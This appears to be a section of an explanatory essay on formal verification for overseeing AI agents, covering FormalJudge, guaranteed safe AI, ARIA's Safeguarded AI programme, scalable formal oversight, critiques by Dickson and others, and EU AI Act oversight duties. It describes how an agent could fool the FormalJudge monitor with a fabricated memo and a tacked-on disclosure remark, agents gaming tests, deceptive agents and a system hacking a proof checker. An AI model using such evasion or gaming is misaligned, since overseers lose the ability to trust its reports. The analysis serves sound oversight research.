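Two further experiments are encouraging for overseers supervising a more capable system. A judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) detected deception by agents ten times its size with over 90% accuracy, while ordinary model judges became less accurate as the agents grew. When FormalJudge gave Claude Opus 4.5 the exact rules it had broken and let it try again, the model's safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds. This is evidence that a model can satisfy precise rules once it is given them.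 It is weaker evidence about requirements the rules leave out, as when an agent revises its code until the tests pass.

### The claim of immunity

Zhou and colleagues claim that this design is immune to persuasive manipulation because the verifier uses only facts from actions and observations, not the agent's explanations. This is true of Z3 but not of the whole system, because the language model that supplies the facts reads text that the agent wrote. Checking whether an agent admitted a failure, for instance, requires reading what it told the user. For some questions, the model also reads the agent's intermediate reasoning. In the version for VitaBench, another language model combines the results, so even the last step isn't purely formal.

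An agent could exploit this by inventing a memo and adding at the end that some of the material reflects general knowledge. The extracting model's instructions count such a remark as disclosure, so the rule that caught the first memo no longer applies. Another rule covers agents that fabricate *after* disclosing a problem, but this agent fabricated first, so the memo passes if the model takes the question literally.

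The researchers tested the system against 348 planted violations, including some that relied on distraction or gradual drift, and its detection rate stayed fairly stable. But another AI model had written these attacks in advance. An agent trained against FormalJudge's verdicts could search for wording that changes one small answer, which may be enough to change the verdict.

FormalJudge therefore makes persuasion harder, because a fluent memo is no longer enough to win general approval, but persuasion is still possible. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining errors come mainly from the language models that interpret the request and extract the facts. These steps still involve translation, though in smaller pieces. In the shop example, ordinary software could read both $60 payments from the ledger without any risk of persuasion, but a language model would still have to choose between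 the two readings of the refund rule.

### Guarantees for whole systems

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues introduced guaranteed safe AI, a more ambitious framework that would make formal checking the main safeguard for powerful AI. In this framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the refund agent, the world model would describe how each request changes the shop's accounts, and the specification would be the limit on the total.

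The guarantee can be a probability. Suppose the proof establishes that, if the world model is right, the chance of harm is at most ε. Write *w* for the chance that the world model is wrong in some way that matters. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + *w*.

If ε is one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the engineers forgot a way to issue refunds, the overall bound is slightly above 1%. Bringing it below 1% requires a better world model rather than further work on the proof.

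ARIA, a British public research funder, has backed this idea with £59 million. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, explains that the programme originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verifiable "gatekeepers". AI then advanced faster than expected, and international agreement on such gatekeepers became less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, and ARIA cancelled a planned call for projects that would have controlled physical systems. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027.

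Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because software fits the four conditions better than most things. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified components, such as the seL4 operating system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers while running on real machines, including a helicopter.

The plan keeps people in the process. Ammann expects that, as AI systems take over the proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, and that people will have to audit these carefully. Part of the programme therefore develops tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions, or help them move between text, diagrams and formal notation. The programme's drug supply chain team interviewed more than 80 professionals as well as building mathematical models, an example of how much conversation it can take to find out what a model should contain.

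Scalable formal oversight is a related research agenda with a narrower goal. Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono coined the term, and von Hippel set out the agenda. An AI system writes a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and people run the program only if a checker accepts the proof. As with Lean proofs, nobody has to trust the AI.

Von Hippel acknowledges that a very capable system might hack the checker, or write code that meets the specification but is dangerous in a way nobody specified. *Proofs, Not Prayers* adds that the approach won't stop a model from teaching somebody to make a chemical weapon, because the harm comes from what the reader learns. Von Hippel considers specification the root difficulty and thinks the whole agenda is probably untenable without better tools for it. He agreed with a reader who objected that better tools only move the problem, because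 no check inside the formal system can establish that the specification describes the world accurately.

### Does the world fit in a specification?

Andrew Dickson makes the most detailed case against formal guarantees in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay. His central objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical things. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which ruled out certain bugs but didn't guarantee anything about the landing. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those numbers, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

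Biology is much harder. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the knowledge required to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

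The best reply is that a useful guarantee can be much narrower. A commenter on Dickson's essay points out that the proposals also include DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. The synthesizer replaces the question "is this sequence harmful?" with "is this sequence on the list?", which a machine can check. This is worthwhile when the list covers most of the danger. But a new pathogen that isn't on the list would pass, and an attacker with a capable AI system might be looking for one.

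Since 2024, AI systems have begun to write formal proofs of millions of lines, so the effort of proving things is much less of an obstacle. This doesn't answer Dickson's objection. He had already granted that AI would probably help with proofs, and thought the main difficulty was building models, measuring the world and specifying harm. The Riemann proof doesn't count against him, because its terms were defined long ago and nothing physical could make it false.

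An overseer must also know that a proof is about the machine actually in use. A customer who talks to a chatbot over the internet can check a proof about a chatbot, but can't check that the same chatbot is answering. Ammann treats this as an open problem too. The refund manager faces the same problem on a smaller scale, since the shop may run a different version of the payment program from the one the engineer verified. For software it controls, the shop can largely solve this by comparing digital fingerprints of the two files. Dickson expects that only continuous inspection would work for a physical device.

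Human values are hard to specify for other reasons. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical, and reports a proof that even simplified versions of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. This means nobody knows a method that solves them quickly in every case. It is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because solvers often handle large practical problems of this kind. A faster solver also wouldn't help with the more basic problem that people disagree about what they want.

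Ammann proposes letting the people affected by a system deliberate over acceptable risks, then combining their preferences with mathematical bargaining methods. A formula could turn stated preferences into a limit without any prose. But customers and managers first have to find out what they are choosing between, and some will change their minds when they hear each other's reasons. If the shop's customers want fast refunds and its owner wants few mistakes, a bargaining formula can produce a compromise, but the two sides still have to agree on what counts as a mistake.

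### What European law requires

According to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the EU's AI Act, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, but a refund agent probably would not.

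The article leaves the form of the interface to the designer, so charts, alarms or proof verdicts could all serve. According to the European Commission summary, though, the measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. Some of the duties fit such interfaces well. For example, a button can stop a system, and a numeric display can help a person notice that something has gone wrong.

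Other duties, such as interpreting the output correctly and deciding when not to use it, require more than a verdict. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that overseers must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much. A green tick could easily make that bias worse. For example, a screening system might come with a valid proof that it applies the same formula to every applicant, and a recruiter who saw the tick could take it to mean that the formula is fair.

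For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. If each would accept a quarter of the false matches, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in 16. But two people looking at the same blurred picture will often make the same mistake. An interface would come closer to that figure if it gave them different evidence, or at least hid each one's answer from the other.
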